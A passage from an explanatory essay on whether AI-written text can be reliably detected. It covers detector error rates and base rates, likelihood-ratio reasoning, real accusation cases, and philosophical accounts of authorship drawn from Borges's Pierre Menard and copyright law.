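### Why success proves more than failure

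The distance between the two sources is at least a detector's detection rate minus its false-positive rate. In Jabarian and Imas's study, Pangram with a threshold of 0.5 flagged at least 97% of each model's texts and none of the human ones. Apart from sampling error, the distance between those human and machine texts was therefore at least 0.97.

On the same texts and at the same threshold, RoBERTa flagged 98% of GPT-4.1's passages but also 95% of the human ones, so its results prove only that the distance was at least 0.03. The two sources were in fact far apart. RoBERTa, which was trained on the output of GPT-2, relied on the wrong differences, so its results alone could have suggested that people and GPT-4.1 write almost identically.

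Failures in newer tests need the same caution. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations of scientific writing, but Originality.ai missed only 27%, so some of the texts that Pangram missed contained evidence that another program could find. These figures are rough because they come from only 33 passages, but they put the distance above 0.7 even for the most successful imitation in the test. At that distance, the best possible detector would be wrong at most 15% of the time if human and machine texts were equally likely.

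Machine text in its default style overlaps very little with published human prose at a length of a few hundred words, so it is wrong to claim that detecting such text is impossible. That claim remains plausible for very short texts and for text that someone has carefully rewritten.

### Writers who resemble the machine

Even when the average overlap is small, a few people may naturally write much like a chatbot. In Garland's illustration, 10% of students write within 0.05 of the machine, so catching 80% of machine essays means wrongly flagging at least 7.5% of honest ones. Capping every student's false-positive rate at 1% limits detection to 6% of machine essays, even if only one student is that close.

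Garland argues that 10% is plausible by citing the 61.3% false-positive rate for TOEFL essays and suggesting that 5% to 20% of students at a diverse university may write very much like a machine. Here Garland infers from the failure of seven weak detectors that the distance between human and machine writing is small, an inference Garland warns against elsewhere in the same paper.

The newer audits provide a check on that share. Suppose 10% of Epoch AI's 99 authors wrote within 0.05 of the machine's default style in their genre. Pangram caught all of the machine's default texts, so it would have had to flag about 95% of these authors' passages, or about 47 of the 495. It flagged none, so such writers probably make up less than about 3% of published authors, if they exist at all.

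Students may be different, because they have less practice, often share a textbook and may all be answering the same narrow question. Garland points out that a 500-word summary of an assigned article leaves little room for individuality, while an essay about personal experience leaves much more. The ETS study suggests that even timed exam essays by non-native speakers can be far from a chatbot's. The distance between these writers' pooled essays and ChatGPT's was close to 1, if the study's detectors were as accurate for them as for other writers.

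The 6% limit is much harder to dismiss, because it applies even if only one student's writing closely resembles the machine's. A test on 99 writers could easily miss someone whose style occurs once in a thousand people. If a student's writing is within 0.05 of the machine's, a detector that catches 99% of machine text would wrongly flag at least 94% of that student's honest essays. A university with 10,000 students might have ten such people, and its average false-positive rate would still be only about 0.1%.

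### Measurements that would settle the matter

Garland proposes an audit that a university could run before buying a detector. The university would collect essays that students certainly wrote themselves, sort them by first language, subject, year and type of task, and measure the false-positive rate in each group. It would also have current models do the same tasks, to measure the detection rate. The audit doesn't require an estimate of the distance between human and machine writing, and it could show that a detector is safe for one group or task and unsafe for another.

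The audit would need several essays from each student to find the rare one who writes like a machine. If a detector falsely flags 1% of 10,000 essays, every student may have a small chance of being flagged, or one student in 100 may have nearly every essay flagged. The overall rate is the same in both cases. To be fairly sure that fewer than one student in 1,000 is flagged this consistently, a university would have to test about 3,000 students and find none who are.

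The essays would also have to be new. Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI and *Style as a Confound* all used human writing from before ChatGPT or its release year, to ensure that no chatbot had written it. They therefore compared recent machine writing with human writing from several years ago, and would miss any chatbot habits that people have since picked up. Having people write under supervision and without devices would give an up-to-date sample, and repeating this each year would show whether human writing is becoming more like the machine's.

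The machine texts need just as much care, and should come from the prompts students actually use, including requests to imitate their own earlier essays. The audit would also have to be repeated as models change. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) sets a detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of human abstracts, then measures how many AI rewrites the detector catches.

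Showing that the distributions of human and machine writing have converged would be harder, because one detector's failure may only mean that the detector is bad. The most convincing evidence would be a series of failures by different methods, including newly trained classifiers and experienced readers, on long texts from current models. So far, these methods have failed on the same texts mainly when someone had shortened, mixed or disguised them.

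## What standard of proof an accusation needs

Even a detector that is usually right will sometimes flag an honest writer. Anyone who acts on a flag needs to know how likely it is to be correct, which can't be worked out from the detector's error rates alone.

Schnell gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays and 5% of human ones. Suppose a university runs it on 10,000 essays, of which 1% are machine-written. It flags 95 of the 100 machine-written essays, but also 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged essays are machine-written. If half of the essays are machine-written, the same detector flags 4,750 machine-written essays and 250 human ones, so a flagged essay has a 95% chance of being machine-written.

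A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 19, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Many universities punish students if a violation is "more likely than not". A flag alone meets that standard only if more than 5% of the essays are machine-written. At exactly 5%, the odds are 1 to 19 before the flag and even after it.

A stricter standard may be fairer. If punishing an honest student is ten times as bad as letting a cheat go, a university should punish only when the probability of cheating is above 10/11, or about 91%. With Schnell's detector, a flagged essay reaches that probability only if at least 34% of the essays checked are machine-written.

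Teachers rarely know the base rate, and even a high one doesn't justify an accusation without some evidence about the particular student. If 60% of a class used a chatbot, the base rate alone makes it more likely than not that any given student cheated. Few people would accept that as proof against a particular student, because it applies equally to the 40% who were honest.

### What a score of "98% AI" means

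Most people would take a score of "98% AI-generated" to mean a 98% chance that a machine wrote the text. Schnell points out that it could also be the share of sentences that look machine-written, the text's rank within a reference collection, or a raw score that the designers converted to a 0-to-100 scale.

A Turnitin score of 20%, for example, means the software estimates that about a fifth of the document is AI writing, not that there is a 20% chance the student cheated. In 2023, according to The Washington Post, Turnitin put its false-positive rate at under 1% for documents that scored above 20%, but at 4% for individual sentences. At the 4% rate, a 30-sentence essay written without AI would have about one wrongly flagged sentence on average, so a single flagged sentence is very weak evidence.

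Even a score meant as a probability depends on the texts the designers used to calibrate it. Suppose half of those texts were machine-written. A score of 98% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where only 1% of essays are machine-written, the odds that an essay with that score is machine-written are 49 to 99, a probability of 33%.

High scores can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the base rate. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from a book she had published in 2019. One detector gave 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage. It may have misclassified the passage because the text was in a model's training data.

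### How many false accusations are tolerable

Soheil Feizi defended his 2023 limit of 0.01% for student work by arguing that nobody would accept a self-driving car that crashed 1% of the time. The table compares his limit with Turnitin's figure for whole documents and the rate in Schnell's example.

| False-positive rate | Honest writers flagged, out of 10,000 | Flagged at least once in 40 essays | Probability that a flagged essay is machine-written |
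|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Schnell's example) | 500 | 8,700 | 16% |
| 1% (Turnitin's upper limit in 2023) | 100 | 3,300 | 49% |
| 0.01% (Feizi's proposal) | 1 | 40 | 99% |

The last column assumes a detection rate of 95% and a base rate of 1%. A detector with a stricter threshold usually catches fewer machine-written essays. If Feizi's limit cut the detection rate to 20%, a flagged essay would still have a 95% probability of being machine-written, but four out of five machine-written essays would go undetected.

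The third column assumes that the detector's mistakes fall on students at random. If they fall repeatedly on the same few, a teacher may treat five flags against one student as five separate pieces of evidence, when they may all come from one habit in the student's writing.

Pangram now reports a rate below Feizi's limit for academic essays, but no independent audit has been large enough to confirm it.

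### How a forensic linguist reports evidence

Courts dealt with disputed texts long before chatbots existed. Forensic linguists compare a disputed text with others whose author is known. Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that this method assumes each person has a distinctive way of using language, called an idiolect, that stays stable enough from text to text to be recognisable.

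The evidence is usually a combination of ordinary choices. Twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", linked the manifesto of the Unabomber, who sent bombs through the American mail, to the writings of Ted Kaczynski. If one comparable writer in four used each of them, and the choices were independent, about one writer in 17 million would use all twelve. The choices are not independent, since someone who writes "presumably" may also be fond of "at any rate", so the combination would be less rare than that.

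A careful way to report such evidence is as a likelihood ratio. The linguist might tell the court that the text is 50 times as probable if a chatbot wrote it as if the student did. The linguist does not say how probable it is that the student cheated, because that also depends on the odds before anyone examined the text. The court judges those odds from other evidence, such as whether the student had access to a chatbot and whether the witnesses are believable. If the linguist also factored in that evidence, the court would count it twice.

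It is the prosecutor's fallacy to take a likelihood ratio of 50 to mean that the student is 50 times as likely to be guilty as innocent. An instructor makes the same mistake by assuming that a detector with a 5% false-positive rate is 95% likely to be right when it flags a text.

The ratio depends on which human writer the linguist has in mind. A chatbot may be much more likely than the average student to produce a text that is nonetheless typical of the accused, so the linguist needs samples of the accused student's writing. These could help even against a chatbot told to imitate the student. Mikros found that GPT-4o's imitations of literary authors remained distinguishable from the authors' real texts, though he also cites a Japanese study in which a newer model's writing was closer to human writing than GPT-4o's. A student's style can also change for innocent reasons, such as an unfamiliar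 subject or help from a tutor.

American federal courts apply the Daubert standard to expert evidence. The judge considers whether anyone can test the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. Mikros doubts that current AI-text detectors meet this standard, partly because they sometimes flag non-native writers' own work as AI-generated. An error rate measured on other people's essays may be badly wrong for the person in court. University panels and publishers usually decide without applying any such test.

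### Two students and a novelist

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over an exam he took in August 2024. The rules allowed class materials but no AI. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that four graders suspected him of using AI, and that one of them entered the exam questions into an AI program and found its answers comparable to Yang's. Yang denied the accusation in a 35-page response and chose a formal hearing.

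The hearing panel unanimously found it more likely than not that Yang had used AI. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and did not rely on a detector. It also pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in his work, repeated excuses, and inconsistencies in his testimony. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the decision on 2 February 2026. It held that substantial evidence supported the finding and that the university had treated Yang fairly, which is a lower standard than deciding for itself that he had used AI.

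The resemblance between Yang's answers and the program's is hard to judge without a comparison. Everyone who took the exam answered the same questions from much the same material, so honest answers might resemble the program's too. Graders could check this by comparing the program's answers with those of earlier students who had no chatbot. The program's answers would also change with the prompt. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) reports that Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing but had to stop.

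The graders' own judgement is just as hard to weigh. Some people recognise chatbot prose very well and others do little better than guessing, and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. TechSpot reports that some of Yang's earlier homework contained a leftover instruction to rewrite the text. An honest writer has little reason to put such an instruction in an answer, so it is much stronger evidence than a smooth style. But it was in the homework, so it could only raise the odds that he had used AI in the exam.

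The second student, Orion Newby, was a first-year at Adelphi University in New York. His professor ran one of his essays through Turnitin, got an AI score of 100%, and reported him. Newby denied using AI to write it. He had worked on the essay with a tutor from a university support program, and in his written objections he cited two other detectors. His parents had run the essay through both, and each put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

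In January 2026 a state judge annulled that finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. After the finding, the professor had emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and had advised him to contest the finding. The judge held that this email undermined the accusation. The procedure was also unfair because Newby could not bring an adviser, the university did not consider the other two detectors' results, and the official who issued the finding also handled the appeal.

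Marber decided that the university had no rational basis for its finding against Newby, but did not decide who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin is reliable. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI.

Whether two scores of 0% outweigh one of 100% depends on the detectors' error rates. If all three had the rates in Schnell's example and made their mistakes independently, the flag would multiply the odds of machine authorship by 19 and each clear result would divide them by 19, leaving the odds at a nineteenth of their original value. But if the two other detectors caught only 40% of machine-written texts, each clear result would multiply the odds by only 0.63, and the three results together would multiply them by about 7.6.

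Publishers do not have to hold a hearing. In July 2026 the debut novelist Jerry Falade lost a deal with Minotaur Books that was reportedly worth over $2 million. According to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026), his agent said an editor had raised concerns and Falade had then given conflicting answers about his use of AI. Falade says he is innocent. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) reports that the agents withdrew the book because they were "no longer able to authenticate" how the manuscript had developed.

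That reason puts the burden of proof on the writer. A university using the "more likely than not" standard has to show that a student probably cheated, but Falade's agents only had to be unsure that he hadn't. A publisher about to spend $2 million may reasonably back out over a 20% risk. But publicly withdrawing a book can harm its author as much as a finding of guilt. When critics accused Jamir Nazir, he was able to produce drafts and time-stamped files, and he kept his prize.

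### "A person could have written this"

A student accused of using a chatbot can always say that a person could have written the text, since people write tidy paragraphs too. Someone who wants to disown a text can make a similar argument. If a manager's account sends an employee a threatening email, the manager can say that anyone could have generated it with a chatbot. Both are right about what people and chatbots can write.

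Neither statement changes the odds by itself, because both are true whoever wrote the text. A chatbot could have produced the email whether or not the manager wrote it, so that fact has a likelihood ratio of one, which leaves the odds unchanged. Hearing the writer say so also adds little, since guilty and innocent people have the same reason to.

The statements are enough to rebut an accuser who claims to be certain. If a critic insists that no human could have written a sentence, showing that a human could have written it refutes the claim. But a university panel needs only a probability above one half, and even a criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, does not acquit because of a doubt that applies equally to every document.

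To change the odds, the writer has to show evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. The student could produce essays in the same tidy style from before chatbots existed, which would raise the probability that this student would write such a text. The manager could show that someone logged in to his account from another country. But if the email mentions a conversation that only he and the employee knew about, his explanation becomes less likely, because an impostor would have had to know about it too.

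Mia Ballard disowned part of her horror novel *Shy Girl* by making a claim that someone could check. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that a test by Pangram's founder suggested AI had generated 78% of the text. *The New York Times* also ran several detectors and found patterns such as gaps in logic and melodramatic adjectives. Ballard denied using AI and said an editor was responsible for the passages. Earlier drafts or the editor's marked-up file could support or undermine that claim, but no document could do so for the bare claim that a machine might have written the book. Hachette investigated and concluded that large portions were AI-generated. It stopped selling the novel in Britain and cancelled the American edition, as The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports.

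### Detectors as a first screen

Some people who would never find a writer guilty based on a detector's score still want to use detectors to choose which texts to examine more closely. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 that number had doubled, and the editor, Neil Clarke, had to close submissions temporarily. Clarke told NPR that he doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors himself, but thinks some detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the results.

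In Schnell's example with a base rate of 1%, a screen reduces 10,000 essays to 590 that need a closer look. Suppose the university then applies a second check that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. About 90 machine-written essays and 25 human ones would fail both checks, so the probability that a flagged essay is machine-written rises from 16% after the first check to 78% after the second.

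A second detector is a poor choice for this check because the same features of style may cause both to make the same mistake. In the 2023 test, all seven detectors misclassified some of the same essays by non-native writers. A conversation with the student or a look at their drafts is more likely to provide independent evidence. Turnitin itself recommends using its score to start such a conversation.

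Detectors may also be good enough for this limited job. NPR cites a June 2026 study that tested four detectors on 160 academic papers. The most consistent, Pangram, recognised AI use in most papers of the two kinds that are hardest to classify: 37 of 40 that mixed human and machine text, and 37 of 40 that a machine wrote and a person rewrote.

One argument against using detectors at all is that they wrongly flag honest students. In the same example, 495 of them would have to explain themselves, and some would do so badly because they were nervous. The second check may also not be independent in practice, because a teacher who has already seen "98% AI" may take a nervous answer as confirmation. A clear result may also reassure a teacher about a student who disguised the chatbot's style. Feizi went further in 2023 and argued that schools should stop policing the use of AI and teach students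 to learn with it.

Clarke's rule for magazines is that suspect submissions should end in "rejection, not an accusation". A wrongly rejected author can send the story elsewhere, so an editor can accept a higher false-positive rate than a university can. This is true only if editors use different methods. If every magazine used the same detector, an author whose natural style triggered it would be rejected everywhere and might never find out why.

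Screening can also change how honest people write. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, compared the atmosphere detectors create to that of "witch hunts". Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client's detectors had flagged a sample she wrote herself. The client chose another writer, but said she did so for experience and fit and that the result was not the deciding factor. To make her prose look human, McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas.

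## What "written by" means

A student who copies out a chatbot's essay by hand has written it in the sense of putting the words on paper, but the chatbot wrote it in the sense of choosing the words. Disputes about authorship are usually about who chose the words. Authorship could be a property of the words themselves, like their spelling, or a fact about how the text came to be. Two identical texts share every property of their words, so if they can have different authors, authorship is a fact about how each text came to be, and the words can only be evidence of it.

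### Menard's *Quixote*

The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges imagined such a pair of texts in his 1939 story *Pierre Menard, Author of Don Quixote*. Menard, a minor French poet, wants to write pages that match *Don Quixote* word for word without copying them. He first considers turning himself into Cervantes by learning Spanish well, returning to the Catholic faith and forgetting the history of Europe since 1602. He rejects this plan as too easy and decides to remain a twentieth-century Frenchman and still arrive at the same words. He completes two chapters and part of a third.

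The narrator then prints the same sentence twice, once as Cervantes's and once as Menard's. It calls history the mother of truth. He considers this routine praise of history when Cervantes writes it, but in Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James, he finds the startling idea that historical truth is whatever we judge to have happened. He also thinks the styles differ, because Cervantes used the ordinary Spanish of his day, while the same Spanish from Menard is archaic and a little affected.

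Aguilar (1999), in *Can Pierre Menard be the author of Don Quixote?*, sets out an argument that the philosopher Arthur Danto built on this contrast. If Menard's chapters are archaic and Cervantes's are not, they must be two literary works, even though the words are the same. But Borges's story is weak support for any theory, because it allows more than one reading. Aguilar points out that Menard wants to write *the* *Quixote* and not another one, so a reader could equally conclude that one work has two authors.

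Another philosopher, Michael Wreen, doubts that Menard wrote anything new. Menard had read the book and counted only an exact match as success, and the same is true of a copyist. Christopher Janaway replies that copying also requires the words to pass causally from one text to the other. He imagines an experiment in which one person writes down a colour and arranges some given words into a sentence, while a second person writes down what they expect the first to write. The two sheets may match although nobody has copied anything.

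Janaway's second person does roughly what a language model is trained to do, which is to predict what people will write. A correct prediction of a text the model was never given isn't a copy. But Menard had read *Don Quixote* as a boy, and a model's training data may well include it. In either case, the words could have come from Cervantes. Menard also burned his drafts, so he had no record showing that he hadn't copied.

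*Hugh Kenner and the Origin of the Work of Art*, an essay on a literary critic who wrote about Menard, describes a deeper problem with Menard's plan. Suppose Menard drafts "truth, whose father is history". He can't know that "father" is wrong without looking at Cervantes, and if he looks and corrects it, he is copying. Without copying, he could match the original only by luck, and he could never check that he had.

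### One text, whoever produced it

The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin drew the opposite lesson from the story in 1986. Goodman had earlier divided the arts by whether a perfect duplicate counts as the real thing. *Goodman's Aesthetics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a perfect duplicate of a Raphael painting is only a copy, because Raphael didn't paint it. In literature, any correctly spelled copy of a novel is the novel, regardless of the copy's history.

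For Goodman and Elgin, a text is a particular arrangement of letters, spaces and punctuation marks. Cervantes was the first to produce the arrangement called *Don Quixote*, so he is its author, and Menard has only given it a new interpretation. According to *Hugh Kenner and the Origin of the Work of Art*, they don't require an author to understand the text. Shakespeare might not have understood a Freudian reading of *Hamlet*, and a monkey at a typewriter wouldn't understand any reading. But a monkey or a machine that produced a text first would still be its author.

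On Goodman and Elgin's account, the words determine which work a text is, and the author is whoever produced it first. Nobody can tell from the letters which of two people that was, so authorship isn't quite a property of the words. Goodman and Elgin also make authorship depend on history, though only on the date.

Davies (1991), in *Works, Texts, and Contexts*, objects that their account treats two different situations alike. In one, several poets are writing short poems at the same time, and two of them happen to produce the same poem. In the other, a single poet's keyboard is connected to two printers. Both situations end with two identical sheets of paper, but the first involves two acts of composition and the second only one. Chatbots can have the same effect as the printers. If two students give the same prompt to a program that always picks the most likely token, they should get the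 same essay without either copying the other.

### Keats's ode, composed again

In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation*, Judge Learned Hand (1936) considered whether the film *Letty Lynton* infringed the copyright in the play *Dishonored Lady*. The film's makers had submitted many older works that used the same incidents. Hand answered that a work must be original to have copyright, but need not be new. If "by some magic" a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" composed it again, he would be an author and could copyright the poem. Other people could not then copy his poem, though they could still copy Keats's.

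The two odes would look the same in print, but whether a publisher had broken the law would depend on which one it had copied. Hand added that a plagiarist is not the author of what he borrows.

Goodman and Elgin would disagree with Hand about the second ode. In their view, Keats is its only author because he produced the text first. This is partly because they and Hand had different purposes. Goodman and Elgin were asking what makes something a copy of the ode, and for a reader any accurate copy will do. Hand was asking who has rights in it, which depends on whether one person took it from another.

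A prize jury's question is more like Hand's. The judges want to know whether Jamir Nazir took his sentences from a chatbot. They wouldn't care if some program had once printed one of those sentences where nobody saw it.

### Who composed the words and who passed them on

A simple test helps to separate composing from transmitting: if the supposed source had been different, would the text have been different too?

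If a user types Nazir's sentence, "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink", and asks a capable model to repeat it, the model will nearly always do so correctly. If Nazir had written "stove" instead of "sink", the model would have printed "stove". Nazir composed the sentence, and the user and the model transmitted it. Similarly, when a model recites a memorised novel, the novelist composed the text.

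Now suppose that a model trained before Nazir wrote the story happens to print the same sentence in response to an unrelated prompt. If Nazir had written "stove", the model would still have printed "sink", so neither transmitted the other's words. Each composed the sentence separately, at least in the sense of settling its wording. By Hand's rule, Nazir is an author whichever sentence came first. Under Goodman and Elgin's rule, if we apply it to a single sentence, he would not be its author if a program had printed it the day before and deleted it. That is hard to accept, since the deleted sentence had no effect on what he did.

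Coincidence is a plausible explanation only for short texts. When several pages match, one text almost certainly comes from the other or both come from the same source. Hand also treated similarity as evidence of copying, and thought that evidence was weaker if the accused had access to other material that would have served as well.

If a sentence has two independent origins, we can also ask which one a later copy belongs to. The philosopher Lee Walters describes the view that a copy belongs to a work only if it is causally connected to that work's creation. Peter Lamarque thinks the reader can decide, so someone who wants to read Black's poem but has only White's identical one can read White's page as Black's. That may be enough for enjoying a poem, but it can't settle an accusation, because a reader's decision doesn't change where the words on the page came from.

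When a student retypes a chatbot's essay, the program composed the words and the student copied them. If the program had produced a different word, the student would have typed it. A recording of the keystrokes would show only that a person typed the essay. The student isn't the author, whether or not a program can be one. Hand would say that the student borrowed the words, and Goodman and Elgin would say that the program produced them first.

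In each of these cases, the model could already have produced the sentence. In 2019, GPT-2, sampling from its full list of tokens, assigned Nazir's sentence a positive probability. That probability depends only on the program and the string of characters, so it would be the same if Nazir had never been born. Saying that GPT-2 *wrote* the sentence in his story means that someone ran the program, that it printed those words, and that the words in the story came from that output. If being able to produce a text were enough to make something its author, GPT-2 would be the author of every story ever written, and so would everyone who can type.

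### What counts as machine-written

So far, one source has chosen all the words. When a person and a model both contribute, someone has to decide how much of the model's work makes a text machine-written, and researchers don't agree. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, collect three definitions:

- Crothers and colleagues (2023) count any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended".
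- Kumarage and colleagues (2024) count the output of a text-generating system that uses a neural language model.
- A survey by a different Wu and colleagues (2025) from those who studied human-like sentences counts text that language models generate, if it is cohesive, grammatical and relevant.

These definitions give different answers even in simple cases.

| What happened | Crothers | Kumarage | Wu |
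|---|---|---|---|
| An old spell-checker without a neural network corrects a person's essay | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot repeats a person's story on request | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A chatbot writes a fluent answer that has nothing to do with the question | Yes | Yes | No |
| A person writes every sentence, following a chatbot's outline | No | No | No |

None of the definitions depends on who composed the words. Under at least two of them, "The Serpent in the Grove" would become machine-written as soon as someone asked a chatbot to repeat it.

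Geng and Poibeau argue that detectors in practice look only for the text that models write in response to the most common and direct prompts. They suspect that researchers who disagree about whether detection is possible often assume different things about how people use models and edit their output. This would explain some of the conflicting results, because whether a detector "works" depends on whether it is meant to catch edited essays.

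A person can also shape a text without writing a word of it. Geng and Poibeau cite an early study in which people could reliably recognise GPT-2's poetry, but struggled when a person had first selected the poems. Choosing one poem out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information. A 100-token poem whose tokens have an average probability of one in five contains about 232 bits, so by this crude measure the person contributed about 4% of it. That small contribution may be why readers take the poem for a person's work.

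In *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) review four kinds of attribution. They treat text that people and models wrote together as a separate problem, and the most complex of the four. A third label, "co-authored", avoids having to class such a text as either human or machine. But it would cover both a student's essay in which a chatbot corrected the commas and a chatbot's essay in which a student changed a few words.

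### A label is a rule applied to a history

Schnell expresses the difficulty in symbols. Let *Z* be the whole history of how someone produced a document, and let *X* be the finished text. A label *Y*, such as "human" or "AI", comes from applying some rule *g* to the history:

$$Y = g(Z)$$

A detector has to infer *Y* from *X* alone. Schnell lists several rules that someone might have in mind when calling a text AI-generated. A text could count if any of a model's words remain in it, if most of its words came from a model, or if a model wrote the first draft. The rule could also depend on where the main argument came from, or on whether the writer could have written the text without help.

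A detector's error rate depends on which rule we use to call a text AI-generated. Suppose that in a class of 100 students, 60 write their essays unaided, 30 have a chatbot correct their grammar, and 10 hand in a chatbot's essay. A detector flags only the essays from the last two groups. If an essay is AI-generated when a machine chose any of its words, the detector has made no mistakes. If a machine must have chosen most of the words, the detector has wrongly flagged 30 of the 90 human essays, a false-positive rate of 33%.

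Schnell describes in his article how he used language models to produce it. In September 2026 he asked GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, whether anyone could ever identify an AI-written essay with certainty, and suggested a link to Turing's imitation game. The model connected the question to statistical decision theory, proposed structures and titles, found possibly relevant literature and generated parts of early drafts. Schnell chose the direction and examples, checked the literature, corrected errors in the mathematics and rewrote most of the sections. He sometimes had another model edit the language of sections he had rewritten, and he asked GPT-5.6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to criticise the manuscript before he submitted it.

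If a text counts as AI-generated when a model chose any of its words, the article almost certainly qualifies. If a model must have chosen most of the words, the article is probably human. A rule about who wrote the first draft gives no clear answer, because the model wrote only parts of the early drafts. A rule about ideas is no easier to apply, because the ideas came from both Schnell and the model, and readers know who contributed what only because Schnell told them. Schnell came up with the question and the link to Turing, and the model came up with the link to decision theory, which supplies the article's central formula.

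Schnell doesn't regard the models as co-authors. He compares them to Maple, an algebra program, which can do a calculation that a paper depends on without becoming an author. In his view, a scholarly author also has to answer for the paper's claims and errors. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics similarly makes human authors responsible for correctness. But taking responsibility can't be enough to make someone an author, because a student who signs a chatbot's essay does that too.

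### From resemblance to a broken rule

An accusation of cheating combines several claims, and Schnell points out that each needs its own evidence. The words of a text can show directly what it resembles. They can also be evidence of which source produced it. That evidence is strong for a long unedited essay and usually weak for a single sentence.

The words of a text are weaker evidence of who is responsible for it than of who composed it. Comparing an essay with a student's earlier work may help show whether that student composed it, but not who submitted it or agreed to answer for it. Whether someone broke a rule depends on what the rule allowed, which the essay doesn't show. At most, the words may help establish what the student did, for example if they include a leftover instruction to a chatbot.

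Each step adds uncertainty. Suppose there is a 95% probability that a model wrote most of an essay. If it did, there is a 90% probability that the student used it, rather than a tutor who was helping. If the student used it, there is an 80% probability that the rules prohibited this. The probability that the student broke the rules in this way is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%.

Even a correct answer about the source can therefore be a poor guide to who cheated. Suppose one student writes an essay in Spanish and has a chatbot translate it into English, in a course that allows this. Another student pays a friend to write an essay without a chatbot. A detector that always correctly identified whether a person or a machine had chosen the words would flag only the first student's essay, even though it was the second student who cheated.
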